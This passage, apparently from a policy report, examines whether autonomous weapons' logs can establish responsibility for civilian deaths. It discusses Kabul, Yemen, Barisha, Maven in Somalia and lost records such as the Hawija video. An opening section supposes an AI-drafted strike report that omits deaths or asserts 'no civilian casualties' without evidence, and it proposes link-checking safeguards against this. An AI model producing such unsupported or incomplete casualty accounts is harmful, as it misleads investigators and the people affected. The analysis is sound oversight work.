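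As a safeguard, such drafts need a link from every sentence to the raw log entries behind it. Software can check that the cited entries exist and that the numbers match, and a person can open the frames to see whether they support the sentence. In the first report, "One military-age male killed" would link to entry 103, where a reader would see the weapon score but no finding of death. "Civilian casualties: none identified" would have no entry to link to, because the drone never checked anyone's status. The officer would have to delete the sentence or replace it with "status not assessed".

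If the draft leaves out a death, no link will lead to it, so the software should also list every entry about people, damaged buildings or ambulances that no sentence cites. For the first report, this list would consist of entries 104, 105 and 106, the evidence that the settings removed. The officer could still leave them out, but would have to give a reason for each.

A real log may produce several hundred such entries, and staff will be tempted to shorten the list with another confidence cut-off, which could remove entry 104 again. Grouping entries that concern the same person or vehicle would shorten the list without discarding the uncertain ones. The military should also keep the AI's first draft along with the signed version, so that investigators can tell whether the software left a sentence out or a person later deleted it.

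## What a log can prove about responsibility

A complete log and a careful report may establish that a munition killed three people in a house. Whether anyone is legally responsible for those deaths is a question of law. Some governments expect that question to be easier to settle for autonomous weapons than for soldiers, because the weapons produce records.

### The argument for recorded weapons

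The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for UN talks, suggests that automatic system logs could help investigators examine how a weapon performed and how people used it. Software could also flag unusual attacks for review, much as banks flag suspicious card payments. According to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a study by Bo, Bruun and Boulanin for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Britain told the same talks that accountability "might even be improved" by such recordings.

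The argument has four premises:

1. The log shows what the weapon sensed and what people ordered.
2. Investigators can obtain the log.
3. The law judges people by what they knew or should have known, and the log helps to establish this.
4. Some person or state then has to answer for the result.

The case for logs is strongest when they are compared with soldiers' testimony. When a soldier shoots a civilian at a checkpoint, investigators depend heavily on his own account, which he has reason to slant, and on comrades who may protect him. There is no other record of why he fired. An autonomous weapon's criteria for attack are stored in a file before launch. Some government representatives told Bo and colleagues that this makes it easier to link a decision to its consequences, because the weapon carries out conditions that its users set. Engineers can also run the same software on a thousand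 other pictures of lorries to find out whether a mistake was a one-off or part of a pattern. On this view, the logs do not have to be perfect, as long as they leave fewer deaths unexplained than testimony does.

Even a full and accurate log can mislead, as a 2010 strike in Takhar, Afghanistan, suggests. People ordered that strike, relying on phone tracking. *Written evidence submitted to UK Parliament Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee* (Breeze, 2023) recounts how analysts came to believe that a Taliban official, Mohammed Amin, had taken over a SIM card and was using the name Zabet Amanullah. The strike hit an election convoy in which a man really named Zabet Amanullah was carrying the phone with that SIM card. A local governor counted ten dead. The NATO-led force insisted it had hit the right man, but everyone who investigated concluded that someone had merged two people's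 identities. A weapon's log of such a strike would correctly show that the weapon hit the phone it was tracking.

### What the rules on attacks require investigators to find out

The legal duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution fall on people, not machines, as the US paper stresses. Investigators therefore need the log as evidence about human decisions, many of which are made before launch.

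To judge distinction, they would ask what the commander meant to attack and whether he had good reason to trust the software. In the hypothetical attack described earlier, the loaded rules prove that he meant to attack rocket launchers. The US paper offers a test for people who rely on a machine's assessment of a target, based on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, how much weight the operator gives to other information, and how urgent the decision is. A flight log can help show how urgent the decision was, but the error rate has to come from testing the machine.

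Suppose tests had shown that the munition's software detects nine launchers in ten and misidentifies one civilian lorry in a hundred as a launcher. If the search area contains one launcher and 200 civilian lorries, the software will on average approve 0.9 launchers and two lorries, so about 69 per cent of the objects it approves will be civilian. A commander who had the test report and an estimate of the traffic would have had reason to know this, but the flight log would contain neither.

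Proportionality depends on what the commander expected. Davit Khachatryan, writing about AI in targeting, calls for a clear record of what information the system used, which options people considered or rejected, and how they weighed expected civilian harm against military advantage. The hypothetical log has "persons detected within 50 m: 0", but the software wrote that entry 26 minutes after the operator enabled the attack. Investigators would need the commander's earlier estimate of how many people lived in the area, which the log cannot supply if he never made one.

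A log is most useful for judging precautions, because it can show which options people still had. In the hypothetical, it shows that the rules allowed the munition to attack after losing contact, which somebody must have decided. Whether that decision was wrong depends on what was feasible, which roughly means what was practical in the circumstances. Breeze points out that the law sets no standard for the quality or amount of intelligence. In 2014 the UN nonetheless criticised Israel for relying on drone footage too poor to show some of the trees in a compound, let alone people.

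### Eight hours over Kabul

The US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is a hard case for the view that recordings can settle responsibility. A human crew carried it out, and it left far more footage than a loitering munition is likely to leave. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 Americans. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, a strike cell in Qatar made a series of assumptions over eight hours and concluded that a car was carrying explosives meant for the airport. The missile killed the driver, a 43-year-old aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, along with two other men and seven children.

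Within three hours, analysts believed the strike had killed three children, according to internal files reported in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. On the same day, Central Command's spokesman said it had "no indications at this time" of civilian casualties. The footage showed where Ahmadi drove but not who he was, and the mistake about him lasted much longer. Officials initially called the attack a "righteous strike", and Central Command's head admitted the error only on 17 September, after separate investigations by The New York Times, The Washington Post and CNN, as Gnych and Purkiss (2021) of Airwars recount.

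The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the strike for 45 days and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly. He found no violation of law, including the law of war. He attributed the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, according to KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*. Video from two minutes before the launch shows a child in the compound. "They 100% did not pick up on the child," Said told reporters (CBS News). He recommended better cross-checking of how crews interpret intelligence and a review of how they assess whether civilians are present (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

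The video proves that evidence of a child was available, but investigators needed interviews to establish that nobody had noticed it, because video doesn't record what an analyst notices. An autonomous weapon's log could provide better evidence on this point. If it showed that the software had given the child a score of 0.30 and ignored anything below 0.50, investigators would know why the attack went ahead and could ask who chose the cut-off.

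A recording cannot establish whether the crew should have seen the child. Said thought it essential to consider the crew's stress after the airport attack. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, was unconvinced. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticised the review for treating the strike as unique when the strike raised questions about the whole drone programme.

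The Kabul strike also only partly supports the second premise. Footage was available to Said within weeks, but the public didn't see it until January 2022, after The New York Times had sued, according to The National Interest's *Pentagon Releases Video of Kabul Air Strike That Killed Ten Civilians* (2022). The newspaper published 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's own investigation a year later, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

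### Individuals, commanders and states

A log may trace every step that led to a death without settling who is legally responsible. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that causation is a matter of fact, whereas attribution is a judgement about who ought to answer. The law makes that judgement in different ways for individuals, commanders and states:

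| Kind of responsibility | What an accuser must prove | What a log can add | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual crime | A person carried out an unlawful attack with the required intent or knowledge | Who enabled the attack, and what information the system gave them | What the person understood and wanted |
| Command responsibility | A superior knew or had reason to know of subordinates' crimes, had control over them, and failed to prevent or punish the crimes | Warnings from earlier attacks, and whether anyone could have intervened | Whether a weapon can count as a subordinate |
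| State responsibility | People acting for the state breached one of its international obligations | Whose weapon it was, and who launched it | Whether the harm was a breach or a lawful accident |

The best-known objection to the fourth premise comes from Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. A crime requires a criminal act and a guilty state of mind. A weapon can perform the act but has no intentions, and the person who launched it may not have foreseen what it would attack. This creates an accountability gap, in which an attack could look in every outward respect like a war crime without anyone being guilty of one. Human Rights Watch thinks that only someone who deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime would be directly responsible. A good log might even help to clear the operator in the hypothetical, who enabled attacks on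 rocket launchers long before the software selected the lorry.

Marta Bo and colleagues note that lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, or knowingly taking a risk with civilians' lives, is enough for a war crime. Bo expects the law to shift from intent towards knowledge and risk, and from people's acts towards their failure to supervise. If she is right, logs will matter more, because they can show that a warning reached someone. But Bo wrote in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI-assisted targeting.

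Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles to using command responsibility to get round the problem of intent. A machine cannot commit a crime, so there is no crime that the commander failed to prevent. The commander may not know what the weapon is about to do. Nobody can punish a machine, and often nobody can stop it in time. If the communications link fails, the commander loses control. Logs could help with the second obstacle. If three earlier munitions with the same software had dived on lorries, and their logs had reached the commander, he could hardly call a fourth such attack unforeseeable.

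The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that a commander can be liable for deploying a weapon with foreseeable and serious targeting defects. But it also says that the doctrine of command responsibility presupposes control over subordinates and fails when applied to autonomous weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. As long as courts require a subordinate's crime, proof of what the commander knew will not be enough to establish liability.

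States are easier to hold responsible, at least in principle. Human Rights Watch thinks lawyers could relatively easily assign responsibility to the state that used the weapon. The Lieber Institute article doubts this when a weapon acts unpredictably, without specific human direction. Human Rights Watch has the better case, because the state's own forces chose to launch the weapon. Proving a breach is harder. Bo and colleagues warn that technical complexity makes it difficult to tell a design defect from a user's malice or a state's negligence.

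The software's opacity adds to this difficulty. Bo points out that courts may be unable to test causation if nobody can reconstruct how the software reached its result. But a court does not always need to know that. If tests had shown that the software mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a launcher, judges could decide whether the commander should have expected such a mistake without knowing why the software made it.

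Other replies question whether there is a responsibility gap, or whether it matters. An article on the ICRC's blog (2019) argues that states must hold commanders and operators to account for every weapon they release, and that the machine will never be their scapegoat. That is a claim about what states ought to do, and the United Nations (2019) recorded that government delegates were divided that year on whether autonomy could create a gap. Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor, argues that the gap matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with soldiers, who commit no war crime when they honestly mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025), he puts the burden on the state to show that a weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation.

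Bo accepts that the gap already exists but sees no reason to treat it as inevitable, since armed forces often call failures in how they plan attacks "mistakes". She also doubts that anyone can make the comparison without statistics on human targeting errors. Heller answers that psychological studies and records of soldiers' accuracy provide a basis for it.

Heller's argument is persuasive about saving lives but weaker about accountability. Suppose soldiers kill 100 civilians by mistake and investigators can hold someone responsible for 20 of the deaths, while autonomous weapons kill 50 and investigators can hold someone responsible for two. Fewer civilians would die with the autonomous weapons, but a bereaved family would be less likely to see anyone held responsible.

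States could also decide in advance who will be held accountable. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* calls for a mechanism to assign accountability to people when forensic evidence is unreliable. This could help when a log is destroyed along with the munition. Such a mechanism is better suited to compensation or dismissal than to prison, since a criminal conviction usually requires proof of a guilty mind. Human Rights Watch objects that compensation without a finding of fault neither deters nor punishes.

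### The name beside the click

The only person identified in the hypothetical log is operator 0417, who enabled autonomous attack. The log lists "rule set 9", "image model 17" and "box B3", but not the officer who set the threshold at 0.90, the engineers who provided no class for a lorry loaded with pipes, or the commander who drew the search area around houses. An investigator in a hurry would start with the operator and might not look for the others.

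Bo cites research by Madeleine Clare Elish, which found that pilots remained the focus of responsibility even as automated systems took over more of the flying. The nearest human operators got the blame when supposedly foolproof technology failed. Courts and investigators may treat weapon operators in the same way.

Approval records for Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system, could be misleading. Bo quotes a source who told +972 Magazine that officers often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. At that pace, one officer could approve 180 targets in an hour, yet a log would list an officer and a time for each approval, as though the officer had made a considered decision. A single entry would lead investigators to the officer, but if the whole unit's logs showed the same pace, they would have reason to question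 whoever set the workload.

Human Rights Watch expects operators and programmers to accuse each other, which could leave a court unable to establish whose instructions led to the attack. Bo and colleagues recommend a clear scheme of responsibilities, so that investigators know who was supposed to make each decision. The log could then include the names of the operator and of whoever approved each threshold, model and search area. Even so, harm may result from several small failures by different people, none of them criminal. For such cases, Bo and colleagues favour routine administrative and safety investigations, which can examine training, testing and procurement without finding a culprit.

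### Bringing a log into court

A court first has to know that the log is genuine. In US federal courts, a party must offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that a record is what the party claims. For a weapon's log, the party would have to show which munition and flight the file came from. An engineer would probably have to explain how the system writes its entries and how accurate its clock is. International criminal courts generally admit evidence more freely and decide later how much weight to give it.

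The chain of custody is the account of everyone who held the evidence, when they held it, and what they did with it. Suppose a resident pulls a memory card out of the wreckage and gives it to an aid worker, who copies it to a laptop and sends the card to a prosecutor eight months later. The defence will ask whether anyone could have swapped the card or changed the file. If the military retrieves the data itself, its paperwork may be flawless, but the force under suspicion will have had the file first, so the court also needs a technical way to detect changes.

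A genuine log can still contain errors. To challenge a logged score of 0.93, lawyers would want their own expert to test the software. According to the Lieber Institute article, the evidence for this can be nearly impossible to obtain when the system's architecture and training data are classified. Victims may not even reach the stage of challenging evidence, because state immunity often blocks their claims. Human Rights Watch notes that US law also shields both the military and its contractors from suits over wartime combat.

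Bo and colleagues explain that outside investigators usually depend on the state being willing to share its records, unless they act under a binding decision of the UN Security Council. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty allows it to offer a state closed hearings, redactions or summaries to protect national security, but the court has no police force to seize a file. In US criminal trials, a judge can let the government replace classified documents with a summary. Such a summary might give the time of an attack but leave out the confidence scores, which the defence may need most.

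A state can refuse to hand over records without necessarily hurting its case. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Britain cited naval secrecy and withheld its warships' orders from the International Court of Justice. The judges drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events supported. A state that expects similar treatment has little reason to produce a damaging log, and it can release the logs that clear its forces.

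## How civilian deaths drop out of official counts

Few weapon logs reach a court, and the public usually gets a casualty figure in an official report. That figure can omit a death even when every log is intact. Officials count a civilian death only if someone classes the dead person as a civilian and assessors find the evidence strong enough before the report closes. That evidence depends on whose accounts the assessors consult and whether anyone visits the site.

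The documented cases are strikes that people ordered, but a death caused by an autonomous weapon would have to pass the same steps.

### Three strikes in Yemen

From 15 March to 6 May 2025, the United States bombed the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. In its Section 1057 report for 2025, the Department of Defense accepts that three of the strikes killed 153 civilians and injured 243. According to the report's table, a strike in the capital, Sanaa, killed five people, one on the port of Ras Isa killed 80, and one that hit a migrant detention centre near Saada killed 68. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) calls the port strike the deadliest the United States has admitted in nearly a decade.

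Other organisations counted the campaign's civilian dead. The Yemen Data Project, a monitoring group, compiles open sources such as videos and lists of victims' names. It records the lowest reported figure unless human rights groups on the ground have verified another. The Costs of War figure comes from Mwatana for Human Rights, a Yemeni group whose staff visited several strike sites and interviewed 59 survivors, relatives and other witnesses. Yeni Yemen's *International Report* relays another count from ACLED, a project that records armed conflicts worldwide.

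| Count | Civilians killed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 131 | 461 air strikes; also counts 384 Houthi fighters killed |
| Department of Defense | 153 | Three strikes; US intelligence, imagery and open sources |
| Costs of War | 208 | Site visits and interviews |
| Airwars | At least 224 | At least 30 incidents |
| Yemen Data Project | At least 238 | 339 strikes; open sources |

The Yemen Data Project also counted 467 injured, almost twice the official number.

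The Pentagon and Airwars agree fairly closely on how many people died in the port and Sanaa strikes. The official figure for the port is four below Airwars' minimum of 84, and the figure for Sanaa is slightly above Airwars' first estimate of three or four. Most of the 71 deaths that separate their totals must therefore come from incidents the Pentagon has not accepted. Airwars lists at least 27 of these. CENTCOM was still assessing 15 incidents when the report closed, and the report mentions no others in Yemen, so about a dozen of Airwars' incidents are neither accepted nor under assessment.

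The gap in Yemen is thus mostly a matter of evidence, because it consists of claims that assessors have not decided, have rejected or never took up. The definition of a civilian probably matters less, though ACLED's figures show how much it can change a count. If ACLED had classed a tenth of its 384 fighters as civilians, its civilian total would have risen from 131 to 169 and exceeded the Pentagon's.

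The Pentagon says that outside groups use different information and methods. It says some rely heavily on media reports, which can be incomplete or wrong, while its own assessors also have planning data and intelligence. This explanation has some merit, since the Yemen Data Project itself notes that few independent investigators can check claims in Houthi territory. But Mwatana did visit sites, and its count is still 55 higher than the official one. The Pentagon also relies on outside groups more than its explanation suggests. Airwars had referred all three accepted strikes to the military, and the 15 open cases also came from non-governmental organisations.

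### Who counts as a civilian

The other large gap in the 2025 report comes mainly from how the Pentagon classed the dead. Since September 2025, US forces have attacked boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the government says belong to drug traffickers. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) reports more than 120 deaths in 2025 alone. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the official count includes none of them. The Pentagon's report covers the campaign through Southern Command's finding that no operation in its area had more likely than not caused civilian casualties. If the Pentagon had classed the boats' passengers as civilians, its worldwide total for the year would have been above 270.

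The count of zero depends on the Pentagon's definition of a civilian casualty, which excludes people who lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. The report calls the campaign's targets "narco-terrorists" who threaten the United States. It refers readers to a chapter on civilians and combatants in the military's law manual, but does not state which category the people on the boats belong to or why.

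Human Rights Watch (2026) considers the campaign law enforcement rather than war, so the rules of war do not permit killing suspects. It calls the deaths extrajudicial executions and had counted at least 221 by August 2026. On this view, the rule that civilians lose their protection by fighting does not apply to the people on the boats.

Nobody disputes that the strikes killed people, so nearly all of this gap comes from how the Pentagon defines a civilian. Even a log that showed every person on deck would leave the official figure at zero as long as the classification stood. A smaller part of the gap depends on who was on board. According to The Intercept, a senior officer on the Joint Staff said in a classified briefing that some of the people killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking. A captive who took no part in hostilities would be a civilian even under the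 Pentagon's definition. The Pentagon has not published what it knew about the individual passengers, so it is impossible to check whether the count is zero under its own definition.

The Section 1057 report also leaves out casualties from weapons that US forces did not operate. It counts those from a bomb dropped by a US aircraft, even if a foreign soldier guided it to the target. But if US analysts find a target and an ally's aircraft bombs it, the report excludes the deaths, however much the US contribution mattered. The coalition against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria instead attributes all civilian deaths to the coalition as a whole, so its figures may differ from the Pentagon's even when both are correct.

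### What assessors accept as proof

Under the Pentagon's "more likely than not" standard, reported civilian deaths are counted in full if the report is judged more likely true than false, and otherwise not at all. If villagers report ten strikes with four civilian deaths each, and each report has a 40 per cent chance of being true, the expected number of deaths is 16 but the official count is zero. If the chance is 60 per cent, the expected number is 24 and the official count is 40. The rule can therefore undercount or overcount deaths, depending on whether assessors usually obtain enough evidence to judge a report more likely true than false.

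In the air war against Islamic State, the US military usually rejected claims of civilian casualties. Azmat Khan of The New York Times obtained 1,311 of the military's assessments through information requests and lawsuits, and published her findings as *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021). The files covered US bombing in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the claims credible, about one in six. According to Consistent Life's *Seeing War's Victims* (2022), a summary of the investigation, it generally rejected a claim because the evidence was vague or insufficient, or because it had no record of an air strike at that time and place.

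The files are only part of a larger set, and not every rejected claim was true, so nobody can calculate the real number of deaths from them. To test the military's conclusions, the newspaper visited more than 100 sites of reported casualties. It then analysed the assessments together to look for patterns. Military officials admit they had not done this, according to *The Civilian Casualty Files* (Khan, 2021).

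Aerial video can miss civilians who are indoors. In the first file Khan read, the military had filmed a site during the hottest hours of the day and noted that it saw no women or children. She told the journalists' network GIJN that they were unlikely to have been outside at that hour. In another case, according to the newspaper's article, reprinted by Rise Up Times, the military found "no civilian presence" in a house where families were napping during the Ramadan fast. Poor or short footage also made it harder to examine strikes afterwards. An assessor who consults only the video may repeat the mistake that led to the attack.

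Rejecting a civilian casualty claim because no recorded strike matches it is reliable only if the strike log is accurate. Khan and Gopal (2018), in *The human tragedies of ‘precision’ bombings*, tested this in Iraq. An Air Force captain who assessed claims at the coalition's base in Qatar told them that investigators had the coordinates of "every single strike" and "100 percent accountability" for their weapons. Khan and Gopal submitted the coordinates of every site they visited to find out whether the coalition or the Iraqi air force had bombed it, and found that the captain's claim did not always hold.

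CENTCOM's spokesman told The New York Times that mistakes happen "even with the best technology in the world", that the command investigates every credible case and that it tries to learn from its errors. The first point is fair, but the second does not explain how the command decides which cases are credible.

A review ordered by Congress reached similar conclusions soon afterwards. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the US government, published *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues) in January 2022. Khan had studied individual files, whereas RAND examined the Pentagon's policies, procedures and resources across its operations. As quoted by the magazine Frontline, RAND found that the department was "not adequately organized, trained, or equipped" to deal with civilian harm, and that lessons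 from one strike did not spread in a way that reduced later casualties.

Michael McNerney, first author of the RAND review, called the official casualty estimates "far too low". For Syria in 2019, the Pentagon reported 21 civilian casualties, while Airwars reported at least 490 and possibly as many as 1,118 (Tritten, 2022, *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes*). RAND considered Airwars' procedures "very rigorous" and the military's "flawed by comparison", yet the Pentagon was often sceptical of outside information. Airwars' counts are uncertain too, as its wide range for Syria shows, but even its minimum was 23 times the official number.

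### The van in Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the house in north-west Syria where Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the head of Islamic State, was hiding. A few hundred metres away, US aircraft fired on a van near the village of Barisha. The attack killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right hand of their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military said they were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots.

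The US radio network NPR sued for the military's confidential June 2020 assessment of the case. According to the document, an aircraft fired the warning shots about 15 metres in front of the moving van. Even at 15 miles an hour, a van covers that distance in just over two seconds. A pilot took an explosion after the first hit as a sign that the van carried weapons, but the assessors could not establish what had exploded. A US official also said that the van had fired on the helicopters, but a later internal email contradicted this.

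The assessors had aerial images and a timeline that recorded events to the minute. They questioned the reliability of the people NPR had interviewed, but apparently did not contact Barakat or any of the others, and nothing in the file indicates that anyone visited the site. One analyst recommended adding a top-secret annex with any intelligence showing that the men were fighters, but in March 2023 CENTCOM told NPR that it had no record of anyone producing one. The military had nevertheless rejected the claim as "not credible".

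The assessors also counted it against the claim that the published photographs lacked metadata, the hidden information in an image file about when and where it was taken. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by a member of Airwars' staff, points out that WhatsApp and Facebook remove metadata automatically, so the copies that circulate online don't have it. To get it, researchers would have to find whoever took the photograph and persuade that person to send the original directly. Airwars had found no demand for metadata in 93 earlier requests from assessors, or in the roughly 1,300 files released to The New York Times. A request in 2020 did not mention metadata either, so the objection may have been specific to this case.

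AI's role in the strike became public only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that most of the US surveillance was focused on al-Baghdadi's compound, and that Maven's software detected a vehicle human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack. Maven was used as a decision-support system, and people made the decision to fire.

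The software correctly detected a vehicle, but neither the detection nor a perfect record of it could show whether the men inside were fighters. The detection still matters to an inquiry because it drew the commander's attention to the van during a raid. An investigator who knew about it could ask what label appeared on the screen and whether that label made a passing van look more threatening. Investigators seldom ask such questions. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target.

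After NPR's reporting and pressure from members of Congress, the Pentagon reviewed the case again. In late 2024 CENTCOM told NPR that it had nearly finished the review and would make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians. According to Shabibi, CENTCOM has never released the results.

The Pentagon says it made no site visits in Yemen because the area was contested, which is true of territory the Houthis hold. Yet the report claims "a significant amount of reliable information" on each of the three Yemen strikes, the same phrase it uses for a 2018 raid in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, where assessors also had site visits and witness interviews. Readers cannot tell from this wording how much weaker the evidence was in Yemen. Assessors who cannot travel could still telephone survivors, as in Barisha, where a news organisation had already found the survivor, or use interviews by groups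 such as Mwatana.

### Before and after Maven in Somalia

Barisha is one case, and it cannot show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. Shabibi tried to find out from Somalia, where US forces also introduced Maven in December 2017. He took Airwars' record of alleged US strikes there and compared the two years before that date with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results:

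| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths can therefore be attributed to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to the higher toll per strike.

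The increase in strikes fits Maven's purpose, which was to find more targets faster. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes by declaring part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The new rules set a looser standard and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Either change could have raised both the number of strikes and the number of deaths per strike, even without AI.

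It is also unclear how much the troops used the software. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that special operators in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it. They later found it sometimes helpful, although more than half of its detections were wrong. The difference in rates could also easily be chance, because the numbers are small, at about nine of the earlier 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of the later 153.

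The headline of the version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is accurate about the timing, but readers may take it as a claim about the cause. Shabibi writes that finding AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. His more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is sound. Palantir told him that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, and a member of the Maven team has argued that AI would have saved the ten people killed in Kabul in 2021. Nobody has supported either claim with data. A proper test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, which would require a record of which strikes used it.

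Official casualty figures would have been useless for comparing civilian deaths before and after Maven. The Intercept (2020) reported that in February 2020 Africa Command still maintained that its operations in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties in more than a decade. Both were in the April 2018 strike near El Burr. By that count, civilian deaths rose from none before Maven to two after it, while Airwars' minimum for the later period alone was 79.

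### Reforms, backlog and closing dates

The Times investigation and the RAND review led to changes. In January 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a 90-day review of how the military handled civilian casualties, with another 90 days to put changes into effect (Kaufman and Liebermann, 2022, *Pentagon commits to do more to prevent civilian deaths in military operations*). An action plan followed later that year, with more than a hundred measures spread over four years (Center for Civilians in Conflict and the Stimson Center, 2024). The instruction of December 2023 gave all commands the same procedures for assessing harm. The second review of Barisha was part of this effort.

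Much of the new capacity has since gone. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and an official told The Intercept that CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had gone from ten people to one. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general described the protection efforts as largely "inactive". Airwars records that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress the same month that no country does more than the United States to minimise civilian casualties. Both statements could be true, since other countries may do even less, but Hegseth's comparison does not show whether one person can work through CENTCOM's cases.

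In the nine months between the end of April 2025 and the report's closing date, CENTCOM accepted three of the Yemen strikes, or one every three months. If it decided the remaining 15 at that pace, it would finish towards the end of 2029. This is a crude estimate, because the cases differ and the team was larger for part of that time, but an official who spoke to The Intercept also expected the backlog to last several years. Hundreds of reports from Iran have come in since. A case that waits that long also tends to become harder to prove, as witnesses move away and people repair or clear the site.

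The annual total leaves out deaths that are still under review as well as those that were rejected. The Pentagon counted only findings made by 1 February 2026, although it did not send the report to Congress until August. It therefore left out any Yemen case that CENTCOM decided in those six months. The text of the report gives the number of open incidents but does not estimate how many people may have died in them, and most news reports lead with the total. The public cannot always follow events in the meantime, either. US forces had carried out at least 104 air strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the start of December, but Africa Command no longer publishes casualty estimates or civilian-harm assessments with its announcements, according to DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*.

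If the military accepts a death after that year's report has closed, it lists the death in a separate table of updates in a later report. The report on 2025 lists nine such deaths, all from 2018. Eight were from the raid in Al Baghdadi, and the ninth was that of the teenage boy from El Burr. None of the nine is included in the 153, and anyone who adds up the headline totals from each year's report will miss them.

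## How records are lost, edited or filtered

The teenage boy from El Burr was added to the official count seven years late, and only because someone had kept the footage. In other cases, investigators have found, or officials have told them, that a record no longer existed. A missing record alone rarely shows whether anyone meant to conceal something.

### Seven ways a record can fail

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the system wrote them, and it is complete if it recorded everything it should have and still contains all of it. Editing damages integrity. Loss and filtering make a log incomplete, or leave it intact but hard to find.

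| Failure | Trace it usually leaves | Can an investigator infer intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Never captured | Recorder settings and standing orders, if they survive | Rarely, unless someone changed a setting shortly before the event |
| Overwritten on schedule | A gap that matches the normal retention period | Not from the gap; possibly if someone ignored a request to stop the schedule |
| Deleted | Fragments on the disk, system logs, back-ups | Sometimes, from the timing and from earlier warnings |
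| Edited | Differences between copies; the editing program's log | Usually that the change was deliberate, but not the reason for it |
| Relabelled | The full content under a wrong date, name or category | Rarely, because a slip and a trick look the same |
| Exported selectively | The remaining files in the original archive; the wording of the request | Only with evidence of what the sender knew |
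| Kept where no investigator looks | The record itself | Only with proof that the person who answered knew where it was |

If a recorder keeps only 24 hours of video, a recording will normally be gone when an investigator asks for it three days later. Its loss looks suspicious if she asked after two hours and the unit let the recorder overwrite it, and her dated request is evidence that the unit was asked in time. Investigators therefore need emails, orders and access logs as well as the damaged record.

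People operated the weapons, computers and phones in the four cases that follow. None involved an autonomous weapon.

### The missing video of Hawija

On the night of 2–3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the Iraqi city of Hawija. The explosives inside blew up, destroying much of the surrounding area and killing at least 70 civilians. The next day a US general said the coalition had seen no evidence of civilian casualties, according to the BBC's *IS conflict*.

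Another Dutch F-16 had filmed the damage that morning on its way back from a different mission. An official inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), or Sorgdrager commission, repeatedly asked for the video. In November 2022 the defence ministry replied that it no longer existed, and the commission published its report without it in January 2025. Two months later a newspaper, de Volkskrant, asked about the video. Staff found it within days on a system at Leeuwarden air base, the minister told parliament in *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2025).

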